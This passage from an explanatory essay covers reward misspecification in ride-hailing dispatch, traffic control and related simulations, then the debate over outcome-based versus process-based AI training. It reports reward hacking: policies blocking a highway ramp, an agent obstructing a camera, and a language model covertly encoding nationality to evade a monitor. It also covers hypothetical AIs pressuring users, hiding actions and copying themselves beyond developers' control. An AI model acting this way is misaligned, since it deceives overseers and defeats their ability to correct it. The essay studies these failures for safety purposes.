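Cities I and II account for 86% of the calls. When each city is weighted equally, the average income gain is only 0.58%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that a short-sighted method already does well in small markets because there are few drivers and riders to choose from. That is plausible, but the small cities also have the least data, so their results could be mostly noise.

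After DiDi launched the system fully in one international market, an unnamed major metric improved by an estimated 5.35% compared with other markets. Several things could explain the larger figure. Three-hour blocks may have hidden much of the gain, the two-week test used a limited version of the system, and the launch market may have differed from the comparison markets in some other way. Rawat concludes that the reliably measured gains are about one percent, because DiDi's existing matching was strong.

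### Newer systems

DiDi has since deployed systems that learn other parts of the dispatch decision. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes one that chooses which possible matches to delay in case a better match appears. The system receives a reward of +1 for each completed trip and a penalty for each cancellation, which is larger when the passenger cancels than when the driver does. A separate limit restricts how often it may delay a match that would have led to a completed trip.

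*ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the handwritten reward with a learned one. The researchers collected pairs of similar decisions, such as offers of the same order to two different drivers, where one led to a completed trip and the other did not, and trained a neural network to score the completed case higher. The paper describes this as learning passengers' and drivers' preferences, but the only preference in the training data is for completed trips over uncompleted ones. A passenger who accepts a long wait because there is no alternative therefore counts as satisfied.

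*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which replaces DiDi's whole matching process. That process predicts whether a driver will accept and whether the driver or passenger will cancel, combines the predictions in a handwritten formula, and then solves the matching problem. Improving one stage may not improve the result. In a simulation of one city, better predictions alone lowered the completion rate by 0.09%, while replacing all the stages raised it by 0.23%.

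GenMatch takes in the whole batch and produces the assignment one pair at a time. It learns mainly by imitating past pairings that were selected because they ended in completed trips.

| System | Live test | Change in completion rate | Change in driver income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN-HOLD | Five Brazilian cities, 28 days, 30-minute blocks | +0.57% | +0.64% |
| GenMatch | Three cities, 14 days, 1-hour blocks | +3.86% | +2.99% |

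Both tests found statistically significant gains over the systems in use at the time, and ALIGN-HOLD now serves DiDi's Brazilian market. It showed gains in all five cities, with larger gains at peak hours. ALIGN-HOLD delayed almost the same share of matches as the older system, so its gains came from choosing different matches to delay.

These percentages can't be added or ranked across years, because the baseline keeps improving. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues replayed historical orders in three cities, DiDi's 2022 method completed 0.5–0.7% fewer trips than the company's current production system. The 2024 system from Yue and colleagues had raised driver income by up to 3.9% in its own simulated tests, but in the replay its trips were worth slightly less in total than the production system's. Simulated gains also differ in size from live gains. In one city, GenMatch improved completion by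 1.17% in simulation and by 5.37% in live use.

### Drivers' pay and who gains

The evidence on drivers' pay is weaker than the headline results suggest. Lyft reports "higher earnings opportunities" for drivers but gives no figure. DiDi's figures are for all drivers' combined income, which can rise while some drivers earn less.

A higher total probably means higher average pay during the experiment, since mostly the same drivers work under both methods. Over months, better pay may attract more drivers. If total income rises by 1.3% and the number of drivers eventually rises by 1.3% too, average pay returns to its earlier level, although riders may get faster pickups. A switchback can't detect this, because a driver who joins after a good week works in both kinds of block. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* advises against switchbacks for such slow responses.

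Drivers and riders don't always gain together. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also ran live tests of ALIGN-HOLD with parts removed. Without the filter that drops ambiguous outcomes from training, completion rose by 0.17% but driver income fell by 0.37%. The fall is small and may be due to chance, but a company that measured only completed trips would have missed it.

In DiDi's 2022 test, driver income rose about three times as much as the completion rate, so much of the extra income may have come from serving more expensive trips and only part from serving more riders. In City VI, income rose slightly while the completion rate fell by 1.1%. A method that values a driver's next location also gives lower weights to riders going where drivers earn little, like the rider going to the suburb in the earlier example. Those riders may wait longer even as the average improves, and a city-wide completion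 rate would not show this.

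## Choosing the metric, and what happens when it is slightly wrong

Like a ride-hailing company's completion rate, every system-wide metric leaves something out, because whoever writes it has to make at least six choices.

| Choice | Options for city traffic |
|---|---|
| What to count | Travel time, speed, stops, fuel or crashes |
| Whose outcomes to count | Vehicles, the people in them, or everyone on the street |
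| Area and period | One highway or the whole city, the morning peak or the whole year |
| How to average | The mean, the slowest tenth of journeys, or the single longest one |
| How to weight the goals | How many minutes of delay are worth one kilogram of carbon dioxide |
| Which limits to fix | For example, a longest permitted wait, whatever it would save to exceed it |

People often make these choices without noticing. A city that uses the mean speed recorded by its highway sensors as a training target has made the first four choices, perhaps only because the sensors were already there.

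### Speed and travel time at a highway ramp

Maximising mean speed can conflict with minimising travel time. Suppose 20 cars are driving along a highway at 30 metres per second and one automated car is waiting on the ramp. If it stays there, the mean speed of the 21 cars is 600/21, or 28.6 metres per second. If it merges and traffic slows to 25, the mean drops to 25. A controller trained to maximise mean speed will therefore keep the car on the ramp, blocking it, and the car will never reach its destination.

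A stationary car can lower the mean speed of this group by only 1.4 metres per second, however long it stands there. But its travel time keeps growing, so mean travel time should expose the problem.

But that depends on how one defines the mean. Over a 3-kilometre stretch, each car takes 120 seconds if the ramp car merges, and the 20 highway cars take 100 seconds each if it doesn't. The mean over completed trips is therefore still lower with the ramp blocked. If the mean also includes the stuck car's time up to the end of the simulation, blocking the ramp gives a higher mean only when the simulation runs for more than 520 seconds, because (20 × 100 + 520)/21 = 120. In a one-hour simulation, the mean with the ramp blocked is 267 seconds.

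In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journey times, so a sensible designer might choose speed as the metric. But this relationship fails in a situation that human drivers almost never create, and a search for higher scores can find that situation.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out the first systematic study of such mistakes. They used four simulated environments: traffic with a few automated cars, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. In each, they defined a "true" reward, trained policies on a slightly different proxy, and measured both rewards.

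The nine proxies that Pan and colleagues used had three kinds of error. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured the wrong concept, and one measured the right thing over too small an area. They then enlarged the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
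|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weights | No | – |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of travel time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Area | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health given too little weight | Weights | No | – |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
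| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weights | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The ramp example comes from this study. With small neural networks, the automated cars merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Once the networks passed a certain size, the policy stopped the cars on the ramp, which raised the mean speed but greatly lengthened the average commute. Tests on the smaller networks would have given a developer little warning of this change.

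Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and the other errors in four out of five. The researchers constructed all nine cases themselves, so the results can't establish a general rule. But the pattern makes sense, because a goal with too little weight still has some influence on training, unlike a missing one. However, a "No" in the table applies only to larger networks. When Pan and colleagues instead trained a Riverraid policy for longer with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

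The choice of true reward is also open to dispute. In the pandemic simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might not accept restrictions before seeing many people fall ill, but some health officials would call it a success.

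In an earlier traffic experiment, described in *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) trained two automated cars to lead groups of vehicles into a roundabout, with a reward based on speed. The policy learned to block one entrance so that new vehicles couldn't enter the simulator, which let those on the other route go very fast. Vehicles that had not yet entered had no recorded speed, so keeping them out did not lower the reward.

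Jang and colleagues added penalties for vehicles that stood still or moved at less than 0.3 metres per second. They then tested the retrained policy with robotic cars in a 1:25 scale model town. Compared with ordinary driving, the mean time in the system fell from 15.7 to 14.8 seconds and the longest time fell from 24.0 to 18.7 seconds. Mean speed also fell, from 0.26 to 0.23 metres per second, so anyone judging by mean speed alone would have rejected the better policy. The comparison is small, with three runs of the policy and one of ordinary driving.

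Later studies reproduced the failures in the same simulators, and AI agents now cheat on some automatically scored tasks. Much of the newer research is about how to train safely on a flawed proxy.

### Why a correlated proxy can still fail

Checking that the proxy and the true goal usually rise and fall together isn't enough to rule out a harmful proxy. Pan and colleagues found that most of their harmful proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward.

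Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why by starting from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as a policy trained on the proxy earning less true reward than the base policy. Mean speed is a correlated proxy because human drivers have shorter commutes when traffic moves faster. But human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation gives almost no information about what happens if one does.

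Their remedy is to subtract a penalty when the new policy spends its time in situations that are rare under the base policy. They prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of the reward under it. The quantity χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies spend their time. To calculate it, one takes each situation and action the new policy produces, divides its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy, averages these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracts 1. The result is zero if the two policies behave identically.

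Suppose r is 0.8. A policy that does familiar things in new proportions might have a χ² of 1 and raise the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. Its true gain is then at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the ramp is blocked 0.1% of the time under the base policy, a policy that keeps it blocked all the time has a χ² of 999. The proxy would then have to rise by 19 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true gain.

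Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators. The table gives the true reward, using the best of four versions of the penalty. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
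| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the disasters in the third column. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about 20% in the pandemic simulation. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which a real designer couldn't do.

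It matters that the penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches. A simpler penalty, like the one based on recorded human driving, compares only the choices the two policies would make in each situation. With insulin, training with the simpler penalty did no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses at every step can add up to a dangerous glucose level. Both kinds of penalty would also discourage useful new behaviour, such as the steady driving that removed the ring-road wave.

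Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy for the worst true reward that would still have a correlation of r with the proxy. If p is the proxy gain, this gives a guarantee of

true gain ≥ r p − √((1 − r²)(χ² − p²))

In the example with a χ² of 1, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.38 to 0.46. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the resulting policies also performed better on average and more consistently than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method across a wide range of possible true rewards.

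The designer still has to guess r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and settled on 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. Their worst-case scores also leave out any run that entered a situation the base policy never visits. They report how often this happened, but harmful exploits seem most likely in those runs.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

People who can't write down a correct reward may still recognise the better of two outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses such judgements to correct a flawed proxy. The method trains a policy on the proxy, and people then judge whether it behaves better than a reference policy. When the proxy has ranked the two wrongly, the method mostly lowers the score of the worse one. It then trains a new policy and repeats the comparison.

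In simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a small grid world, this repair matched or beat every alternative tested, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. A program that knew the true reward supplied the judgements, so the experiment doesn't show how well the repair would work with people, who may be less consistent. With insulin, further training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, because the repair had removed only the faults that training had found so far, and longer training found others.

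Each round of this process also requires a trained policy and a record of how it behaves, which may be dangerous to obtain outside a simulator. A method called EARS avoids this by asking about imagined outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, published it in September 2026. It works as follows:

1. Two language models, one prompted as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, draw up a short list of measurable outcomes. For a pandemic, these might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown.
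2. The models turn each outcome into a short piece of code and estimate its likely range.
3. A program invents pairs of results by drawing values at random from those ranges. The two results in a pair differ in at most two outcomes, to make them easier to compare.
4. The program selects the pair whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far, and a person or a language model chooses the better result.
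5. After many such choices, the program finds a weight for each outcome that fits the answers.

Suppose a city wants to minimise the mean journey time plus w times the longest wait at a light, both in minutes. Officials prefer a 20-minute mean with a 4-minute longest wait to a 19-minute mean with a 10-minute wait. That means 20 + 4w is less than 19 + 10w, so w is more than 1/6. They also prefer a 19-minute mean with a 6-minute wait to a 20-minute mean with a 4-minute wait, so w is less than 1/2. The next question should ask officials to compare two outcomes that would rank differently if w were 0.2 than if it were 0.4.

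The alternative is to ask a language model to write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave Gemini 3 descriptions like those a careful official might write. In one test, Gemini wrote a reward directly from each description, and in the other it used the same description to answer EARS's comparison questions.

They then ranked 500 simulated runs by the resulting reward and by the correct one. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table covers five of the six goals they tested.

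| Goal | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, mainly health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, treatment cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, mean speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed with safe gaps and smooth driving | 0.27 | about 0 |

A score of 0.85 means that the two rewards rank about 92% of pairs of runs in the same order, and 0.27 means they do so for about 63%. On the sixth goal, the pandemic with political cost, neither method scored above 0.45. But EARS reached 0.73 on it when the answers to its questions came from the correct reward, with some random errors. This suggests that the outcomes it had listed were probably adequate, and that the problem was in the description or in how the language model applied it.

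These results are promising for a method that never runs the system, but no person answered the questions and the researchers trained no policy on the learned rewards. The 500 runs came from policies trained on the *correct* reward, so none came from a policy that had learned to exploit faults in the learned one. A proxy that leads to reward hacking could also score well on such a test.

EARS can also accurately recover a bad goal. One of its two traffic goals is the mean speed of all vehicles, the measure that led Pan and colleagues' larger policies to block the ramp.

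### Fixed limits

A designer can also rule out some outcomes with a fixed limit. If the metric only puts a weight on waiting, a large enough benefit elsewhere can justify any amount of it. A four-minute limit would forbid the earlier plan that held three cars at a side street for an extra twenty minutes.

Highways around the Twin Cities of Minneapolis and St Paul have had such a limit for ramps. Ramp meters are traffic lights that briefly hold cars back so they join the highway a few at a time. In autumn 2000, after drivers complained, the Minnesota legislature had the meters turned off for several weeks.

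Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* reports that without the meters, highway traffic volumes fell by 9% and travel times became much less predictable, but the average delay on the ramps fell by 2.3 minutes per vehicle. It concludes that metering reduced total travel time across the highways and ramps.

The benefit was unequal, though. *Ramp Meters on Trial*, which analysed two highways during the same shutdown, found that metering on Route 169 helped trips of more than three exits and hurt shorter ones. It also warns that even where metering speeds up the highway, it may not shorten whole trips once ramp delays are included. A study that measured only highway speed would have missed both problems.

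The state then introduced a new timing system that also manages waits on the ramps, according to the National Operations Center of Excellence's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*. The Star Tribune's *Early adopter* puts the longest wait at four minutes. Shorter ramp waits may have slowed the highways. The US Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) found that highway travel times on four test corridors rose by 5–10% between 2000 and 2001. But this is a simple before-and-after comparison, so traffic may have changed for other reasons.

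Limits also have weaknesses. Unless the metric also counts waiting, a one-minute wait scores the same under a four-minute limit as a wait of three minutes and fifty-nine seconds. A limit on ramp waits can also push a queue back onto local streets where no sensor counts it, much as vehicles waited outside Jang and colleagues' simulator. On a very busy day it may be impossible to satisfy every limit, so someone has to decide beforehand which limit to relax.

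Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. This is largely right, because a constraint protects only against harms that somebody has thought of. But it is often easier to say that nobody should wait twenty minutes than to work out how much each minute of waiting should count.

### Changing the metric and recording why

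Nobody anticipates every flaw in a metric, so operators need a way to notice a bad one and replace it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that operators keep a document for each system and update it as long as the system runs. The document records what the system optimises, why the designers chose that objective, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. One of the paper's worked examples covers traffic control.

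For the highway ramp, such a document might state that mean speed is a proxy for travel time, and that the operator will review that choice if any vehicle waits longer than five minutes. Writing this down takes little effort and gives outsiders something to check. However, the proposal is a template with worked examples, so its effect on real systems is still unknown.

Facebook revised the metric for its News Feed without revealing whether the revision worked. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a post from Partnership on AI, which Facebook helps to fund, describes the case. Around the end of 2017, Facebook gave its News Feed team a new goal, "meaningful social interactions", as a proxy for users' well-being. It surveyed thousands of people about what they found meaningful, trained a model to predict their answers, and used the predictions to rank posts.

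Facebook estimated that related changes to its video service cut the time people spent on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. That is strong evidence that the company accepted a short-term loss in its old metric. But it published no results for well-being, which was the reason for the change.

Planners in California used to assess new developments by how much they would delay drivers, so widening a road could make up for the traffic from a new shopping centre. Caltrans, the state's transport department, explains that the effort to eliminate delay led to larger roads and more driving. Since July 2020, agencies have had to assess vehicle miles travelled instead (California Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation, *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*), so the extra driving itself now counts as the harm.

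Vehicle miles travelled suits decisions about where to build, but it would be a poor training target for traffic lights because it ignores the time people spend in queues. The change also took seven years. The legislature passed the law in 2013, the state adopted its guidelines in 2018, and the requirement took effect in 2020. That pace is tolerable when planners apply the metric, but a learning system could exploit a flaw within a single training run.

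### A better average with more losers than winners

Even a metric that measures the right thing can improve while most people end up worse off. Compared with having no link, the split of drivers that minimises average travel time on the Braess network shortens the trip by 20 minutes for 500 drivers and lengthens it by 2.5 minutes for the other 3,500. The average still improves because the gains total 10,000 minutes and the losses 8,750.

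One could instead give more weight to time lost than to time saved. If k drivers use the link, each of them takes 40 + k/100 minutes and everybody else takes 65 + k/200. Let w be the weight on a minute lost compared with a minute saved. The net benefit of opening the link is then

k(25 − k/100) − w(4,000 − k)k/200

and the best number of drivers on the link depends on w.

| Measure | Best number on the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by the old routes | Average |
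|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (w = 1) | 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| Lost minutes count 1.2 times | 125 | 41.3 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| Lost minutes count 1.25 times or more | 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| Longest journey | 0 | – | 65 | 65 |

A fairly small change in the weight is enough to close the link because the average gain is only 20 seconds. A project with larger benefits would still be justified under much heavier weights on the losers.

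Minimising the longest journey protects the worst-off driver but does not count delays to anyone else. A controller trained on it would add three minutes to a thousand short journeys to take ten seconds off the longest one. A weighted measure avoids this extreme, but whoever chooses the weight has to justify it.

The comparison also depends on the starting point. If the link is already open and everyone uses it, each journey takes 80 minutes, and limiting the link to 500 drivers makes everybody better off. Compared with the situation before the link opened, the same limit leaves 3,500 drivers worse off.

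The period over which the metric is calculated matters too. If drivers take turns, as Hoffmann and colleagues suggest for slower routes in general, each can use the link one day in eight. On any given morning, 3,500 people lose 2.5 minutes, but over eight days every driver averages 64.7 minutes and nobody loses. A metric calculated separately for each day would not show this.

### Who may set the weights

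Engineers can calculate what follows from each weight, but not which weight is right. For example, two groups of researchers used the insulin simulator with opposite goals. Pan and colleagues took cost as the true goal, on behalf of a patient who struggles to pay, and treated health risk as the flawed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse.

Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Their larger policy reduced the health risk but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. A patient with good insurance might accept that treatment, while another might have to ration the insulin. Neither research group made a mistake, and a hospital would have to ask its patients which goal to use.

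Partnership on AI's post argues that the people a system affects should have a say in its metric, and that designers can also consider people who don't use the system, such as drivers delayed by ride-hailing cars. It acknowledges that nobody knows how to ask a billion users what the metric should be. EARS could make the question easier to answer by asking people to choose between two concrete results. In the published tests, however, language models stood in for the stakeholders in listing the outcomes. If the models overlooked a group, the list would contain no outcome for that group to give weight to.

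A city has an advantage here because it already has elected officials and public hearings. It can also let residents try the alternatives. Minnesota's drivers used their highways with and without ramp meters, and the share who wanted all the meters switched off fell from 21% in 2000 to about 14% in 2001, according to the US Department of Transportation. The new system's shorter ramp waits may have contributed to the drop.

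The result of a vote can depend on what people know about their own position. If the 4,000 Braess drivers voted after learning their permanent routes, 3,500 of them would have a reason to close the link. If they voted before a daily draw for the 500 places, each would save about 20 seconds a day on average by keeping the link open, so all of them would have a reason to do so.

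## Scoring results or scoring steps: the alignment dispute

A city could train its traffic lights on its engineers' ratings of each timing change instead of on travel time. This is process-based training, which rewards each step that a supervisor judges sound. Outcome-based training rewards only the final result, so training on a system-wide metric is outcome-based.

Process-based training scores every step instead of only the final result, which can make learning faster. Its scores also come from judgement instead of measured consequences, which affects what the system can discover and how it can cheat. The alignment dispute is mostly about the source of the scores, while most of the mathematical theory is about how many there are.

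### The case for results

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems will soon have learned most of what human data can teach them. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an action before anyone sees its consequences. A system trained that way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They therefore want "grounded" rewards based on measured consequences, such as students' exam results for a language tutor.

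A grounded reward can still come from a person. Someone who eats a cake made from an AI's recipe and reports how it tastes is measuring a consequence of the recipe, whereas a cook who rates the recipe after only reading it is prejudging it.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a program that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, then produced another hundred million by trial and error with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker gives an undisputed result in seconds, and they acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not extend to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards.

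For those problems Silver and Sutton propose a reward with two levels. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a mixture of signals, such as heart rate, sleep and steps, that the system trains on. The user's reports of how satisfied they are then adjust the mixture. Silver and Sutton expect this to correct many bad rewards gradually. If a system told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that systems acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

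### Can feedback correct a flawed reward?

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but expects this plan for steering it to fail. A system rewarded for the user's step count could raise its reward by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could do so by bribing the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the system a reason to pressure the user into reporting satisfaction.

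Suppose the network can mix 100 signals. Byrnes argues that if a sufficiently capable system could exploit every possible mixture in some dangerous way, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. The argument depends heavily on that premise, which Byrnes supports with examples and a challenge to write down a reward that nobody can exploit, but does not prove. Silver and Sutton give no example of a safe mixture and no experiment.

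The disagreement seems to be about timing. Developers now train a system, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this routine to keep working for quite a while and to produce profitable systems. It would fail once a system could foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it was doing. Silver and Sutton's gradual correction works only if the flaws show up while people can still act on them.

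A second problem is that a trained system chooses plans by its own learned prediction of reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The actual reward corrects the prediction only after the system has acted, which is too late if it has copied itself to a computer outside its developers' control.

Byrnes is writing about future systems whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Today's language models learned most of their behaviour from human text, and Byrnes accepts their apparent niceness as some evidence in their favour. So evidence from current models, good or bad, is only partly relevant to this argument.

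### The case for steps

In a 2022 post for Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue that people often trust a result because they understand the process that produced it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it; they could not have chosen the design by launching a thousand telescopes and keeping the one that did best.

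They apply the same idea to research. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. An AI system could search for studies, keep only randomised trials on similar people, and combine the results. A person can check any of those steps in minutes, while effects on health might take years to appear and would be hard to attribute to the supplement.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry about which abilities outcome-based training favours. Feedback comes quickly when an AI is trained to keep people watching videos or to persuade them in a short conversation, but slowly or not at all when it is trained on policy or long-range forecasting. If developers train only on results, AI could become very good at persuasion well before it can help people decide how to deal with persuasive AI.

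Advocates of scoring steps argue that it is safer because a system rewarded for sound steps gains nothing by tampering with a measure of the result. This is persuasive, but it relies on supervisors being able to recognize a sound step. On the ring road, for example, most drivers would have approved of closing a gap, even though doing so can worsen traffic overall.

The main objection to scoring steps is commercial. A commenter on Ought's post asks why the people who maintain a step-by-step system would keep it that way, since they would face strong pressure to optimise the whole system for its final result. The post largely concedes this and explains how it would happen. In a question-answering system, for example, one part might write search queries, another extract passages and a third summarise them. If the company adjusts all three to raise user ratings, the first part may start writing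 odd queries that happen to suit the second. The ratings then go up, but nobody can check the parts separately any more.

The commenter thinks cost might give companies a stronger reason than principle to keep systems in separate parts. A robot maker can reuse one general vision component in many products, which is cheaper than training each robot from camera to motor.

The objection has turned out mostly right for mathematics and programming, where developers now train reasoning models heavily on whether the final answer is correct. The pressure to train on results should be weaker for thirty-year forecasts, where there is no result to train on, although a company could still train on whether customers liked the forecast.

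### MONA: short-term reward with long-term approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a design between the two. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected future rewards

while MONA picks the action that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces each step only to the extent that the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

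In their first experiment, a language model turned a description of a programming task into test cases, then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered very little. The following numbers are invented to show the difference.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Overseer's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total for this step |
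|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy. MONA never credits the first step with the second step's reward, so the model would have no incentive to prefer trivial tests even if the overseer didn't notice the difference and approved of all tests equally.

The experiment had the same result. Over ten runs of each method, the model trained the ordinary way earned high measured rewards by writing tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same correct output, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower measured rewards and did much better on the good tests.

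In a second experiment, the model reviewed simulated loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed. A monitor checked the model's notes for mentions of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to secretly encode nationality in its notes and use it in its decisions. In a third experiment, a simple agent on a grid earned points for moving a block to a target in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to obstruct the camera and score twice. MONA prevented the cheating in both experiments.

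Farquhar and colleagues are clear about the limits:

- MONA does nothing about cheating in a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The system also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking.
- If the overseer's approval depends on observed results, cheating over several steps can return.
- The system won't learn a strategy that is excellent but makes no sense to the overseer.

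Silver and Sutton complain that human oversight puts a ceiling on performance. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder. An overseer would probably have marked it down. Silver and Sutton most want to find strategies that people don't understand, while Farquhar and colleagues see such strategies as the main danger. Both can be right. In Go the reward is exactly what the players want, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be either a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

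Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the current risks are too small to justify the lost performance. Byrnes considers it too limiting for the most capable systems. The MONA experiments show that the mechanism works, but the researchers built each environment around a known way to cheat, and both language-model tasks had only two steps.

### Early experiments in mathematics

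Two older studies compared the methods directly on mathematics. One, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), used primary-school problems and found that both kinds of training led to similar rates of wrong answers. But training on answers alone left more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The study's best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the previous best system.

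In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained models to pick the best of many candidate solutions to competition problems. A model trained on people's ratings of each step picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers.

These results are outdated as measures of ability, but the first study's distinction still matters because a right answer doesn't show that the steps behind it were acceptable.

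### How much a result reveals about each step

Final scores can reveal a lot about individual steps if the records are varied enough. Suppose a run with steps A and B scores 5, one with B and C scores 7, and one with A and C scores 6. Even though nobody scored the steps separately, if their values add up to the final score, A must be worth 2, B 3 and C 4.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this. They fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the recorded totals. The error in the estimated value of a new policy is then at most a constant times

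H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With the other terms fixed, twice as many steps require about eight times as many runs. That is a real cost but a manageable one.

C measures how well the records cover what the new policy will do. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and action, of a pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency in the records. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two options at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, C is only 2. A complete run that matches the new policy would appear about once in a million records, but the theorem doesn't require one.

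For a language model, however, the situation at each step is all the text so far. The 20th situation then includes the previous 19 choices, and C itself rises to about a million, so the theorem still holds but guarantees very little.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies that harder case. In Emadi's model, each later step blurs the difference that an earlier one made, so the information in the final result shrinks by a factor η per step. Roughly, n results can reveal the effect of a choice made k steps before the end only if

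n × Δ² × η^k ≥ 1

where Δ² is the strength of the original signal. Emadi's example is a semiconductor factory with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and a Δ² of 0.2. If η is 0.85, final tests can reveal the effects of stages up to about 47 steps back, so the factory needs at least one check along the way. If η is 0.90, the limit is 72 steps and final testing is enough.

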